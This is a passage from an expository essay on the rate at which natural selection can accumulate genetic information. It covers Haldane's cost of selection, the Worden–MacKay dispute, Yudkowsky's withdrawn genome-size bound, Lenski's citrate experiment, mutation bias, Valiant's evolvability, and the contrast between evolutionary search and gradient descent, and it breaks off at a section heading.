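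The calculation is easiest for organisms with one copy of each gene. Let $p$ be the share of the new version and $s$ the disadvantage of the old one. In one generation, a fraction $s(1-p)$ of the population dies selectively, and $p$ rises by about $s\,p(1-p)$. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the deaths per unit of progress, which is $1/p$. If the new version starts at a share $p_0$, the total is

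$$D = \int_{p_0}^{1} \frac{dp}{p} = \ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

The strength of selection cancels out. If the new version starts in one organism out of 10,000, $D$ is about 9.2, so the selective deaths add up to about nine times the population. For animals with two copies of each gene, the total is twice as large if one copy of the new version gives half the benefit of two, and larger still if one copy gives none.

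Haldane took deaths equal to 30 times the population as typical for one replacement. He also supposed that a species could spare about a tenth of each generation, so one replacement would take about 300 generations. He thought this agreed with how slowly species were observed to change. Nunney describes this result as a limit on the long-term rate of adaptive evolution.

*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) expresses the deaths that selection requires in terms of information. It measures the information in a genetic change by how improbable the change would be by chance. A neutral variant with a share $p_0$ of the population has a probability $p_0$ of taking over, so selection that makes this certain supplies $\log_2(1/p_0)$ bits. Each bit halves the range of possible outcomes. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this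 is Haldane's formula, so each bit requires deaths equal to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, times the population size.

Kimura estimated that a species typically has a substitution load of 0.199 per generation, which is the fitness lost while selection replaces one gene variant with another. This corresponds to a gain of about 0.29 bits of genetic information per generation. Over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when most of the main animal groups appeared, he estimated a total of around $10^8$ bits, or about 12 megabytes.

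These figures depend heavily on how many deaths a species can spare. If it could spare half of each generation instead of a tenth, Haldane's 300 generations would become 60. In *Substitution load revisited*, Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2024) found that the debate over Haldane's limit had confused several different arguments. They examined the one about spare offspring, which they thought nobody had fully addressed, and concluded that selection can account for a high proportion of deaths.

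### Worden against MacKay

In 1995 Robert Worden published a limit that was meant to hold for sexual species as well. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restated it and defended it against a rival. He counts only information that shows up in an animal's body or behaviour. If a population with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed animals becomes entirely blue-eyed, it gains one bit. When each pair has $n$ offspring on average, the most that the species can gain in the long run is

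$$\log_2\frac{n}{2} \text{ bits per generation}$$

This is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. All the traits under selection share this total, so any one part of the body typically gains a small fraction of a bit per generation. Worden conceded that his mathematics was not rigorous but expected any error to be small compared with the other things that slow evolution down.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999, using a model he describes in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (MacKay, 2002). In the model, a genome is a string of $G$ positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and then only the fitter half survives to breed.

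Without sex, children differ from their parents only through mutation. Once a genome is better than random, mutation harms it more often than it helps, so children are on average less fit than their parents. Selection has to make up that loss before it can increase fitness. The population gains roughly 1 bit of information per generation.

In sexual reproduction, each child inherits every position at random from one parent or the other. This shuffling creates variation without lowering the average. If a fraction $f$ of the positions are good, the number of good positions varies between children by about $\sqrt{Gf(1-f)}$, and keeping the fitter half raises the average in proportion to this spread. The gain per generation is therefore of the order of $\sqrt{G}$.

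For a genome of 1,000 positions, half of them good at the start, MacKay's formula gives a gain of about ten good positions in the first generation. All 1,000 are good after about 80 generations, compared with about 2,000 generations without sex.

MacKay applied both rates to human ancestry. He assumed that our ancestors split from the other apes four million years ago and had ten-year generations, which gives 400,000 generations. At 1 bit per generation, selection could have contributed only 400,000 bits. At the faster rate, it could have contributed between 40 million and 4 billion bits, depending on the size of the genome. He put the difference between human and chimpanzee DNA at about 700 million bits, but much of it may be neutral.

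Worden's first objection, that MacKay never properly defined information, has some merit. Ten extra good positions in a random genome of 1,000 amount to only about 0.3 bits, because nobody could tell which positions had improved. But by the end, the population has gone from random to fixed at all 1,000 positions, a gain of 1,000 bits in 80 generations. If each position affects something visible, Worden's own measure also gives more than 12 bits per generation in a population where his limit is 1, so the disagreement cannot be just about definitions.

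Worden's second objection is that fitness is more like a product than a sum, in that a single zero makes the whole thing zero. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell, for example, needs every one of its enzymes. A protein's shape also depends on its sequence in a very complicated way.

Multiplication alone has little effect on MacKay's result. Ranking individuals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, so the same half of the population survives. Zeros are the bigger problem, because when a part is useless until all the others are in place, selection cannot favor partial progress, and shuffling genes does not change that. MacKay's model is reasonable for a trait like height, which many genes each affect slightly, but it is a poor model of how a new protein first arises.

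Worden also works through the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. It evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. At the beginning of a stage, about one animal in 16 has the right combination by chance, and the descendants of these animals need about 130 generations to become half the population. The ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden could not think of a way for sexual reproduction to speed this up.

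If the ten improvements are independent, however, sex can bring them together in the same animals. All ten can then spread during the same 130 generations, and the rate rises to 0.3 bits. Without sex, animals with different improvements compete, and one line of descent tends to displace the rest. Worden's lower figure is right if each stage builds on the last.

Worden estimates that animals have had brains for about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, its design would contain at most about 10 million bits, or little more than a megabyte. The rapid growth of the human brain took less than 1 per cent of that time, so he infers that humans have very little brain design that other primates lack. At MacKay's rate, selection could have added far more information to the design.

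### A 25-megabyte ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, tried to turn these limits into a figure for the human genome, but the attempt failed and he later withdrew it. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), he was defending the claim that people can do things evolution could not do in the lifetime of the universe. He argued that copying errors limit how much complexity a species can keep, however long evolution runs. He was answering the objection that natural selection has been running for 3.85 billion years, so its combined achievements must be beyond human intelligence.

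He started from the same limit as Worden. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has picked one in eight, which is 3 bits of information. He estimated that mammals get roughly 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genes in the population.

Under a principle known as "one mutation, one death", removing a harmful mutation takes one death on average, however harmful the mutation is. A mutation that kills every carrier disappears at once, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 animals before it causes a death. A species therefore needs as much selection to preserve an unimportant piece of DNA as an important one.

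Mammals make about one copying error per $10^8$ bases, the letters of DNA, in each generation. A genome with $10^8$ meaningful bases therefore suffers about one harmful error per copy, and Yudkowsky concluded that 1 bit of selection could not support any more than that. Each base holds 2 bits, so the ceiling is

$$10^8 \times 2 = 2 \times 10^8 \text{ bits} = 25 \text{ megabytes}$$

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes, so nearly all of it would have to be junk. Yudkowsky took the Human Genome Project's finding of only about 25,000 genes as confirmation. In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that if the argument was right, either it should not be so hard for computers to surpass billions of years of evolution, or 25 megabytes is enough for almost anything.

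Other commenters pointed to MacKay's work, and Yudkowsky wrote a short program to test the argument. Each pair of simulated parents had four children, and the fitter half of the population survived. At a mutation rate of 0.1 per position, his rule predicted the population could maintain 10 bits, but it maintained about 20. Wei Dai, another commenter, rewrote the program to run faster and tried a genome of 1,000 positions with a mutation rate of 0.005. The rule predicted 200 bits, but the population maintained about 947.

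A later commenter removed sexual reproduction from the program. At a mutation rate of 0.1, the population then maintained 6 bits, and halving the rate roughly doubled that, much as Yudkowsky's rule implies. When the fittest animals mated with each other, the figure rose to about 25 bits, so the rule was wrong for sexual organisms.

The summary on LessWrong explains the error. Even if every mutation causes one death, a single death can remove many mutations, because the animals that die tend to be the ones carrying the most. If animals carry $n$ harmful mutations on average, the number varies between them by about $\sqrt{n}$, so eliminating the half with the most lowers the average by about $\sqrt{n}$. If all 3 billion human bases mattered, each child would have about 30 new harmful mutations, and selection could remove 30 per generation once the average person carried roughly a thousand.

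In general, let $G$ be the number of meaningful bases and $m$ the error rate per base. There are $Gm$ new errors per generation, and selection can remove at most about $\sqrt{G}$, so

$$Gm \lesssim \sqrt{G}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad G \lesssim \frac{1}{m^2}$$

With an error rate of $10^{-8}$, the ceiling rises from $10^8$ bases to $10^{16}$, millions of times the size of the human genome. This assumes random mating and perfect elimination of the less fit half, and real selection is much less efficient. But the calculation still shows that the original ceiling does not follow from its premises.

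Yudkowsky later added a warning and an addendum to the post. He withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation, which was his own contribution, and asked readers to cite only the biologist George Williams's older arguments and the gene count. He kept the broader belief that species gain something like 1 bit per generation, because it seemed to fit the time evolution has taken. He still saw no reason to think that a dog is more complex than a dinosaur.

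The part he kept has less support than it seems to. A count of protein-coding genes leaves out the DNA that controls when and where those genes are active. Observed evolutionary times can show that species gained information slowly, but not that they could not have gained it faster.

### A bound that depends on population size

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that covers both sexual and asexual populations. They define information by comparing what happens with selection to what would happen without it. Imagine running evolution many times from the same starting point. Let $\psi(u)$ be the probability of an outcome $u$ with selection and $\varphi(u)$ its probability without selection. The information is

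$$D = \sum_u \psi(u) \log_2 \frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}$$

$D$ is zero if selection makes no difference to the outcome, and $2n$ bits if selection determines the letter at $n$ positions in the DNA where chance would have left any of the four.

The bound on how much $D$ can grow in one generation is

$$\Delta D \le k N \langle C \rangle$$

Here $N$ is the number of individuals in the population. The number $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. $C$ is the cost of selection, a measure of how unequal the individuals' chances of reproducing are, and the angle brackets mean its average over the possible states of the population. If a type $g$ makes up a share $x_g$ of the population and has $w_g$ times the average number of offspring,

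$$C = \sum_g x_g w_g \log_2 w_g$$

When everyone has the same fitness, $C$ is zero. When the fitter half of the population does all the breeding, $C$ is 1.

Take 1,000 asexual organisms, half with a fitness of 1.1 and half with 0.9. Then

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.1 \log_2 1.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \log_2 0.9) \approx 0.0072$$

and the bound is $1 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.0072$, or about 7.2 bits in the first generation. With sex it would be twice that.

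The population does gain 7.2 bits in that generation, but most of that gain is temporary. Without selection, the fitter type's share would stay near 50 per cent, give or take 1.6 percentage points. With selection it moves to about 55 per cent, so the two sets of outcomes barely overlap and $D$ is large. Eventually one type takes over, and the only information left is which one. Each type would have had an even chance without selection, so the lasting gain is at most 1 bit. The bound, summed over the whole takeover, is about 70 bits.

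Hledík and colleagues explain the difference by separating the outcome of evolution from the route to it. Strong selection on one gene forces the population along a particular route, which accounts for most of the cost. Weak selection barely changes the route, and in the best case it yields $N$ bits per unit of cost. At the opposite extreme, only the carriers of one new mutation breed, so the whole population has it after a single generation, and each unit of cost yields 1 bit.

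They attribute the earlier limits to the models Kimura and Worden used, which leave out chance and led them to conclude that a species gains at most 1 bit per unit of cost. The new bound is higher by a factor of about $N$. One explanation for the factor is that selection affects each individual's survival separately. These effects are mostly redundant if they all concern the same gene, but they can add up if they are spread over thousands of genes.

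How fast selection can work depends on how much individuals vary in fitness. García-Pintos (2022), in *Limits on the Evolutionary Rates of Biological Traits*, derived limits on this speed that also cover mutation and drift, and found that a trait's average can change quickly when both the trait and fitness vary a lot. Selection can't change a uniform population, however large it is.

For a sexually reproducing population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03, the bound allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations would be enough to specify 10 per cent of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. In MacKay's simulated population of 1,000, the bound is 2,000 bits per generation, but the average gain is about 12.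 Doubling the population would double the bound but hardly change the gain in his model.

They also studied how much information a population can maintain, Yudkowsky's original subject, and found no general bound. Under strong selection, the amount per unit of cost is about $\ln 2/\mu$ bits, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate, which resembles his rule. Under weak selection, it can be larger by a factor of about $N$. In one simulation with 1,000 genes and 40 individuals, selection shifted each gene by less than a tenth of a bit, but together the genes held 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012.

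Hledík and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that selection constrains 8.2 per cent of the human genome. That is about 250 million bases, two and a half times Yudkowsky's ceiling. They add that these regions probably hold less than 2 bits per base, since other sequences could do the same job. The true amount of information could therefore be close to 25 megabytes, though not for the reason Yudkowsky gave.

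### An eye and a new food

In 1994 the Swedish biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long an eye would take to evolve, which cannot be worked out from limits on information. Their sequence starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one. The patch sinks to form a cup, the cup's opening narrows, and part of the transparent filling thickens into a lens. They divided the sequence into changes of 1 per cent in some length or optical property, and checked by calculation that the image became sharper along the way.

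The sequence took 1,829 steps. Multiplying 1.01 by itself 1,829 times gives a total change by a factor of about 80 million. Nilsson and Pelger then assumed weak selection and little variation, so that a trait changes by only 0.005 per cent per generation. The number of generations $t$ follows from

$$1.00005^{\,t} \approx 80{,}000{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad t \approx 364{,}000$$

For a small sea animal that breeds once a year, this is less than 400,000 years. More than a thousand eyes could have evolved one after another since the start of the Cambrian.

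They called the estimate pessimistic, and in some respects it is, because the changes happen one at a time when several could have happened at once. But they did not simulate a population. They assumed that useful variation was always available, started with working light-sensitive cells, and left out the brain changes needed to use a sharper image. Their result shows that reshaping an eye is quick when every small change helps, but not how long sight takes to evolve from nothing.

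The best evidence of how fast selection can produce a new ability that needs an unusual mutation comes from bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestral strain. Every day, his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population to fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. The broth contains a little glucose and much more citrate, which this species normally cannot take in when oxygen is present.

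For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations could use the citrate. In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported that one population had evolved the ability by about generation 31,500. They reran evolution from samples they had frozen along the way. Later samples produced citrate users more often than early ones, which suggests that some earlier mutation had made the ability more likely to evolve. Genome sequencing later showed that the bacteria had always had a gene for transporting citrate, and that an accidental duplication had placed a copy of it next to a control sequence that is active when oxygen is present.

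The conditions caused part of the delay. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich gave *E. coli* citrate with little or no other food, so that any cell able to use it had an immediate advantage. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using strains. The first mutations appeared in as few as 12 generations, and improvements followed within 100.

The same species needed 31,500 generations to evolve citrate use in one experiment and 12 in another. In Lenski's flasks, selection mainly favored fast growth on glucose, and a cell that could use citrate only weakly gained little from it. The 12-generation result does not explain why Lenski's late samples did better than his early ones under the same conditions, so the population's history probably mattered too. But 31,500 generations is a poor measure of how hard it is for these bacteria to evolve the ability, since an experimenter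 who wanted it could have had it within weeks.

### Years, generations and trials

A process can take many years simply because its generations are long. The table converts three of the figures above into time, at the pace of Lenski's bacteria and at 25 years per generation, roughly the human pace.

| Change | Generations | At 6.6 generations a day | At 25 years a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gene replacement (Haldane) | 300 | 45 days | 7,500 years |
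| Citrate use in Lenski's flasks | 31,500 | 13 years | 790,000 years |
| Reshaping an eye (Nilsson and Pelger) | 364,000 | 150 years | 9 million years |

An asexual population, or one in which improvements must come one after another, gains one bit of information or less per generation. A sexual population with many small, independent improvements available can gain much more. Nobody has measured where the evolution of the brain falls between these cases, so a single figure such as 1 bit per generation is a weak basis for claims about how hard brains were to design.

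Evolution looks worst when measured in trials, counting each birth as one trial. MacKay's model with 1,000 parents has 2,000 births per generation. The sexual population uses about 160 births for each bit it ends up with, and the asexual one about 4,000. Lenski's successful population went through more than two trillion cell divisions before it could use citrate.

Shorter generations don't reduce this waste, because it comes from how little each trial reveals. In MacKay's example, an animal with a defective protein has two grandchildren instead of four. That number doesn't indicate what was wrong with the protein, and thousands of other animals may be failing for the same reason. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness, as Turing proposed, learns far more from each failure.

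## What it means to call variation blind

Biologists who call mutations random mean that mutations do not arise because they would be useful. Heat can cause mutations, but these mutations have no particular tendency to help an organism withstand heat. Merlin (2010), in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation*, takes this example from the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson.

In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested the claim that variation is blind. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria, each from a few cells, and then exposed them to a virus that killed most of the bacteria. If contact with the virus caused resistance, each culture should have contained roughly the same number of resistant cells. Instead, the numbers varied enormously, as they should if the mutations had happened by chance before the exposure. A mutation ten doublings before the exposure leaves about a thousand resistant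 descendants, while one in the last doubling leaves one or two.

Bacteria under stress sometimes mutate faster. Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb have argued that some of these mutations are not random, since they occur when and where the organism needs them. Merlin replies that the mechanisms behind them do not specifically produce helpful changes. A higher mutation rate makes both helpful and harmful mutations more likely. *Evolutionary honing in and mutational replacement* (2023) disagrees with both sides, arguing that mutations are neither accidents nor direct responses to need, because the chance of each one depends on complex information in the genome. Even on that view, mutations do not anticipate the lineage's future, because the information that influences them comes from its past.

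The word "random" also suggests two stronger claims, that all mutations are equally likely and that all changes of form are equally likely. Both are false, and biologists knew the first was false before they knew the structure of DNA. Welch (2016), in *What's wrong with evolutionary biology?*, complains that people make uncontroversial findings sound exciting by confusing the different senses of "random mutation".

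### Some mutations are more common than others

DNA has four letters, A, C, G and T. Geneticists call a change between A and G, or between C and T, a transition, and any other change of one letter a transversion. Each letter can change into three others, and only one of those changes is a transition, so about 33 per cent of mutations would be transitions if all were equally likely. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, counted 206 transitions and 178 transversions in ordinary *E. coli*, or 54 per cent transitions. The bias is stronger in vertebrates, for which *Evolution of the germline mutation rate across vertebrates* reports 2.3 transitions for every transversion, or about 70 per cent. Mutation rates also depend on a letter's position. In humans, the pair formed by a C followed by a G mutates ten to eighteen times as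 often as other pairs, according to *New insights into the generation and role of de novo mutations*.

Sane and colleagues also changed the bias by deleting DNA-repair genes, which gave them strains whose mutations ranged from 97 per cent transitions to 98 per cent transversions. They then measured how about 100 single mutations from each strain affected growth. The share of beneficial mutations was largest in strains that reversed the natural bias and up to ten times smaller in strains that exaggerated it. The likely reason is that *E. coli* has been producing transitions at a high rate for so long that most of the helpful ones have already spread, so the natural bias now favours a type of mutation with few benefits left.

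Mutation bias can also determine which of several improvements evolves. Suppose one mutation raises fitness by 2 per cent and another by 1 per cent, but the second arises ten times as often. By Haldane's rule, their chances of escaping accidental loss while still rare are about 4 and 2 per cent, so the weaker mutation is five times as likely to take hold first. This seems to be common. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* reviews cases in which biologists measured fitness and found that the variant that usually evolved was often one that mutation produced unusually frequently, even though fitter ones existed.

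### Inherited structure

The effect of a mutation on the body depends on how the body develops. Centipede species have from 15 to 191 pairs of legs, but adults almost always have an odd number of pairs, apparently because of how their segments form. Selection has little chance to favor a centipede with 16 pairs, because development almost never produces one.

Inherited structure can also make useful changes more likely. Sexual reproduction, for example, combines variants from two parents who both survived to breed, so nearly every variant a child inherits has worked in at least one adult body. A new combination of such variants is much more likely to work than a random string of DNA.

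After a gene is duplicated, one copy can keep its old function while the other accumulates mutations. People can tell red from green because an accident in an ancestral primate duplicated the gene for a light-sensitive pigment, and the two copies came to respond to different wavelengths.

The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart argued that development itself makes useful variation easier to produce, and called this facilitated variation. In a growing limb, muscle cells move in from elsewhere, nerves grow out to them, and blood vessels spread into tissue that is short of oxygen. A mutation that lengthens the bones can therefore produce a longer limb that works, without separate mutations for the muscles, nerves and vessels. Development is also modular, so a mutation can change one part without changing the rest. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on a single gene in parts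 of fruit fly larvae that normally become legs, wings or antennae, and eyes grew there. The gene starts a process in which many other genes take part, and does not itself contain a plan of an eye.

For single molecules, the networks of equivalent genotypes described earlier play a similar role. Andreas Wagner, who did much of the work on these networks, later looked for mutations that make further mutations more likely to help. *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* (2023) reports 681 such mutations in the protein landscape that were also beneficial themselves, or 0.39 per cent of all mutations in that landscape. When Wagner randomly shuffled the fitness values among the sequences, only about two remained on average. Selection favours these mutations for their immediate benefit, and the improved odds for later mutations are a side effect.

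### Lande's equation

In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how a population responds when selection acts on several traits at once:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\beta$$

The left side is the change in the average of each trait in one generation. The selection gradient, $\beta$, lists how much relative fitness rises per unit increase in each trait while the other traits stay the same. The matrix $G$ describes the heritable variation. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the traits, and its other entries are the covariances, which measure how much pairs of traits vary together.

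Take the lengths of an animal's forelimbs and hindlimbs, in centimetres. Suppose that each has a heritable variance of 1 and that their covariance is 0.8, so animals with genes for long forelimbs usually have genes for long hindlimbs too. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta \bar{z}_1 \\ \Delta \bar{z}_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \beta_1 \\ \beta_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

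The table compares this population with one in which the two lengths vary independently. Each pair of numbers gives the forelimbs first.

| Selection favours | $\beta$ | Change if independent (cm) | Change if correlated (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer limbs all round | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.18, 0.18 |
| Longer forelimbs only | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.08 |
| Longer forelimbs, shorter hindlimbs | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.02, −0.02 |

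The correlation between forelimb and hindlimb length nearly doubles the speed at which the animals become taller. When selection acts only on forelimb length, the correlation causes hindlimb length to change too. When selection favors a greater difference between the two lengths, the correlation makes the response five times slower.

*Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (Kounios, Clune and colleagues, 2016) compares the sideways pull to the keel of a sailing boat, which makes the boat travel in a different direction from the wind. If the fitness landscape has only one peak, the population still reaches it, as long as it has some variation in every direction it needs. If there are several peaks, the sideways pull can change which one it reaches.

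### Whether evolution can learn

Lande's equation takes $G$ as given, but mutations can change how traits vary together, so $G$ evolves too. *Intelligent design without a creator?* (Watson, 2017) uses the same example of limbs to explain why this matters. If each limb varies independently, an animal needs several mutations to become taller, and it may be worse off with only some of them. If the limbs vary together, one mutation can lengthen them all, so it can be an improvement by itself.

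Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, suggested that evolution can learn from past environments to produce useful variation, in the same sense that a neural network does. Genes regulate one another, and mutations can strengthen or weaken these connections. If two traits have been useful together, selection tends to favour connections that produce them together. Watson and others had shown that this process is mathematically equivalent to a simple rule for training neural networks, which strengthens connections between units that are active at the same time.

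Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested the idea with a simulated network of genes that builds an insect-like body. The body has four parts, each with two useful states, such as front wings or no front wings. That makes eight useful bodies, if each body and its exact opposite count as one. Selection favoured only three of them, one at a time, and switched to the next every 20,000 generations for 9 million generations. The researchers then started the network from random gene activity, without further selection, to see which bodies it would produce.

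At moderate rates of switching, the network mostly produced the three bodies that selection had favoured, and only occasionally produced others from the set of eight. It had picked up accidental features of the three examples, such as which wings happened to go with which tail. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, and one remedy is to penalize complicated models. Kouvaris and colleagues did the equivalent by making every connection between genes reduce fitness slightly. With this penalty, the network produced all eight bodies, including the five that selection had never favoured. If the penalty was too large, the network retained nothing useful about its past.

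Critics can reply that this ability is a by-product of past selection and gives no foresight about new problems. Kouvaris and colleagues agree that selection cannot favour a trait for benefits that have not yet appeared, and Watson writes that the process involves no explicit "thinking ahead". The network could produce the five new bodies because the programmers had built all eight from the same parts. If the next environment had required a part that was useless in all the earlier ones, past selection on the network would not have helped and might have hindered adaptation.

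A simulation by Kounios and colleagues has a similar limitation. On a landscape with many peaks, a population in which each gene controlled one trait never found the highest peak in 1,000 attempts, while a population with an evolved network of genes found it from all 1,000 starting points. But the network had evolved on that same landscape, over up to 1,600 rounds of 5,000 generations each, so the simulation tested it only on a familiar problem.

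Both simulations are evidence that inherited structure can make later evolution much more efficient. This is a mixed result for the evolutionary argument. The image of the drunkard understates how good evolution's trials may have become by the time large brains evolved. But someone who hopes to repeat evolution on a computer can't assume that simple random changes to a program will be as productive as mutations in an animal whose useful structure built up over hundreds of millions of years.

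### Valiant's definition of evolvability

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who had earlier founded a mathematical theory of learning from examples, used it to ask what selection can produce in a reasonable time. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, considers an organism that has to respond to $n$ conditions, each of which is present ($+1$) or absent ($-1$). The conditions might be the presence of various proteins in a cell, and the response might be to make another protein or not. For each combination of conditions $x$, let $f(x)$ be the best response and $r(x)$ the organism's actual response, both either $+1$ or $-1$. If $D(x)$ is the probability of meeting that combination, the organism's performance is

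$$\text{Perf}_f(r, D) = \sum_x f(x)\, r(x)\, D(x)$$

This equals 1 if the organism always responds correctly, 0 if it is right half the time, and $-1$ if it is always wrong.

In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of $r$, and each variant goes through a limited number of experiences. If any variants perform better on average than the current version by at least a small margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a variant that performs about equally well replaces it, which may be the current version itself. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if, for every ideal function in the class and from any starting point, this process reaches a performance above $1 - \varepsilon$ with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is any small error. The numbers of variants, experiences and generations must grow only polynomially with $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

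Any class that is evolvable in this sense is also learnable in polynomial time, because a learner can imitate selection by scoring variants on its examples. Some classes that are learnable in polynomial time are not evolvable.

Rules such as "make the protein if conditions 1 and 4 are both present" are evolvable, at least when all combinations of conditions are equally common. The number of generations grows roughly as $n \log(n/\varepsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of conditions and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The number of experiences is much larger, since the proof allows each variant about $(n/\varepsilon)^6$ of them, or a trillion for ten conditions and an error of 0.1.

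Parity functions are not evolvable. In a parity function, the right response is "yes" if an odd number of the conditions in some hidden subset are present, and "no" otherwise. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, a parity rule based on any other subset is right exactly half the time. An organism that has identified nine of ten relevant conditions therefore performs no better than one that responds at random, so selection cannot favor it. This is an extreme case of the flat ground that Chatterjee and colleagues described.

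A different kind of rule would not help much. For any rule $r$, the squares of its performances against all $2^n$ parity functions add up to 1, so its performance can be 0.01 or more against at most 10,000 of them. With 50 conditions there are about $10^{15}$ parity functions, so almost every rule that evolution could try would look useless.

The same problem is easy for a learner who can examine individual examples. Suppose there are three conditions and the learner sees three examples. When only condition 1 is present, the right response is "yes", so condition 1 must be in the hidden subset. When 1 and 2 are present, the response is still "yes", so condition 2 is not in it. When 1 and 3 are present, the response is "no", so condition 3 is in it. In general, each example gives one equation about which conditions belong to the subset, so with 50 conditions, 50 independent equations are enough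 to identify the subset.

Selection can't use the examples this way, because it compares only total performance over many experiences. The mathematician Vitaly Feldman proved that this is the essential restriction. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* explains that the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned by proposing hypotheses and being told how well each one performs.

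But parity is an unusually favourable case for the learner. The method of solving equations fails if some of the examples are wrong, and nearly all known methods of learning from unreliable data could work from averages over many examples. Valiant also concedes that parity functions look biologically unnatural. He takes this as a prediction of his theory, but it is weak evidence, since organisms may never have needed such functions. Evolution can also build complicated functions in stages, with the products of one stage serving as conditions for the next, provided that every stage is beneficial by itself. Valiant's results show that a learner with access to individual examples can have an enormous advantage over selection, but not how large the advantage is for a problem like building a brain.

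### What foresight adds

Good engineers also learn from the past, so like the networks of genes in Watson's simulations, they first try changes that are more promising than random ones. But engineers can also predict the effect of a change before making it, whereas in evolution each variant has to develop in a living organism before selection can act on it. The Wright brothers tested up to 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel in 1901, which was much quicker than building 200 gliders. A calculation or a few minutes' thought can eliminate a bad design even faster.

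Foresight also lets people abandon a line of work early. Selection removes a variant for doing worse than its competitors now, but cannot remove one for having poor prospects. Piston engines were still improving in 1930, but by then the English engineer Frank Whittle had concluded that they and propellers would not suit very fast flight at high altitude, and he patented a jet engine. His first jet engine ran in 1937, and no British jet flew until 1941. Until then, anyone who judged engines only by their current performance would have dropped the jet.

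Whittle's backers paid for several years of inferior engines because they expected a better one at the end. Evolution can cross a stretch like this only by luck, and a short calculation shows how much luck it needs. Suppose that a new ability requires two mutations in a fixed order, and that the first lowers fitness by a fraction $s$ until the second arrives. If each mutation occurs at a rate $\mu$ and the population is large and asexual, carriers of the first mutation make up about $\mu/s$ of the total. Among $N$ cells, the second mutation then appears in one of these carriers about

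$$N\mu \cdot \frac{\mu}{s}$$

times per generation. With a billion cells, a mutation rate of one in a billion and a disadvantage of 1 per cent, this happens once in 10 million generations, or about 4,000 years at the pace of Lenski's bacteria. If there are two harmful stages instead of one, the factor $\mu/s$ applies twice, and the wait becomes about 40 billion years. Drift in small populations, spare copies of genes and changing conditions can all provide easier routes, but none of them aims at the far side. For an engineer who knows what is there, a second bad stage may only double the work.

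These advantages depend on how well the engineer can predict. Whittle could calculate what a jet engine should do because the physics of air and heat was well understood. AI researchers have had no comparable theory of intelligence, and have often had to build and run a system to find out what it can do.

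## Evolutionary search on computers, compared with gradient descent

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers can predict the effects of small changes to these parameters, even without a theory of intelligence. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the network's error. An evolutionary algorithm can train the same network by making random changes and keeping the ones that help, so researchers can compare the two methods directly.

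### The two methods step by step

Take a network with only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and suppose that its error is

$$L = (a-3)^2 + (b-1)^2$$

The error is zero when $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. Both methods start from $a = b = 0$, where the error is 10.

The simplest evolutionary algorithm adds a small random number to each parameter, measures the new error, and keeps the change only if the error fell. Suppose the first random numbers are $+0.3$ and $-0.4$. The error drops to 9.25, so the algorithm keeps the change. The next pair, $-0.5$ and $+0.1$, would raise the error to 11.93, so the algorithm discards it and draws again. Larger versions keep a population of candidates, and some combine parts of two candidates to make a new one.

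Gradient descent instead calculates the slope of the error for each parameter, which is $2(a-3) = -6$ for $a$ and $2(b-1) = -2$ for $b$. The list of slopes is the gradient. The method then subtracts from each parameter its slope times a number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leads to $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, where the error is 6.4. After ten steps the error is about 0.12.

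### What a gradient costs

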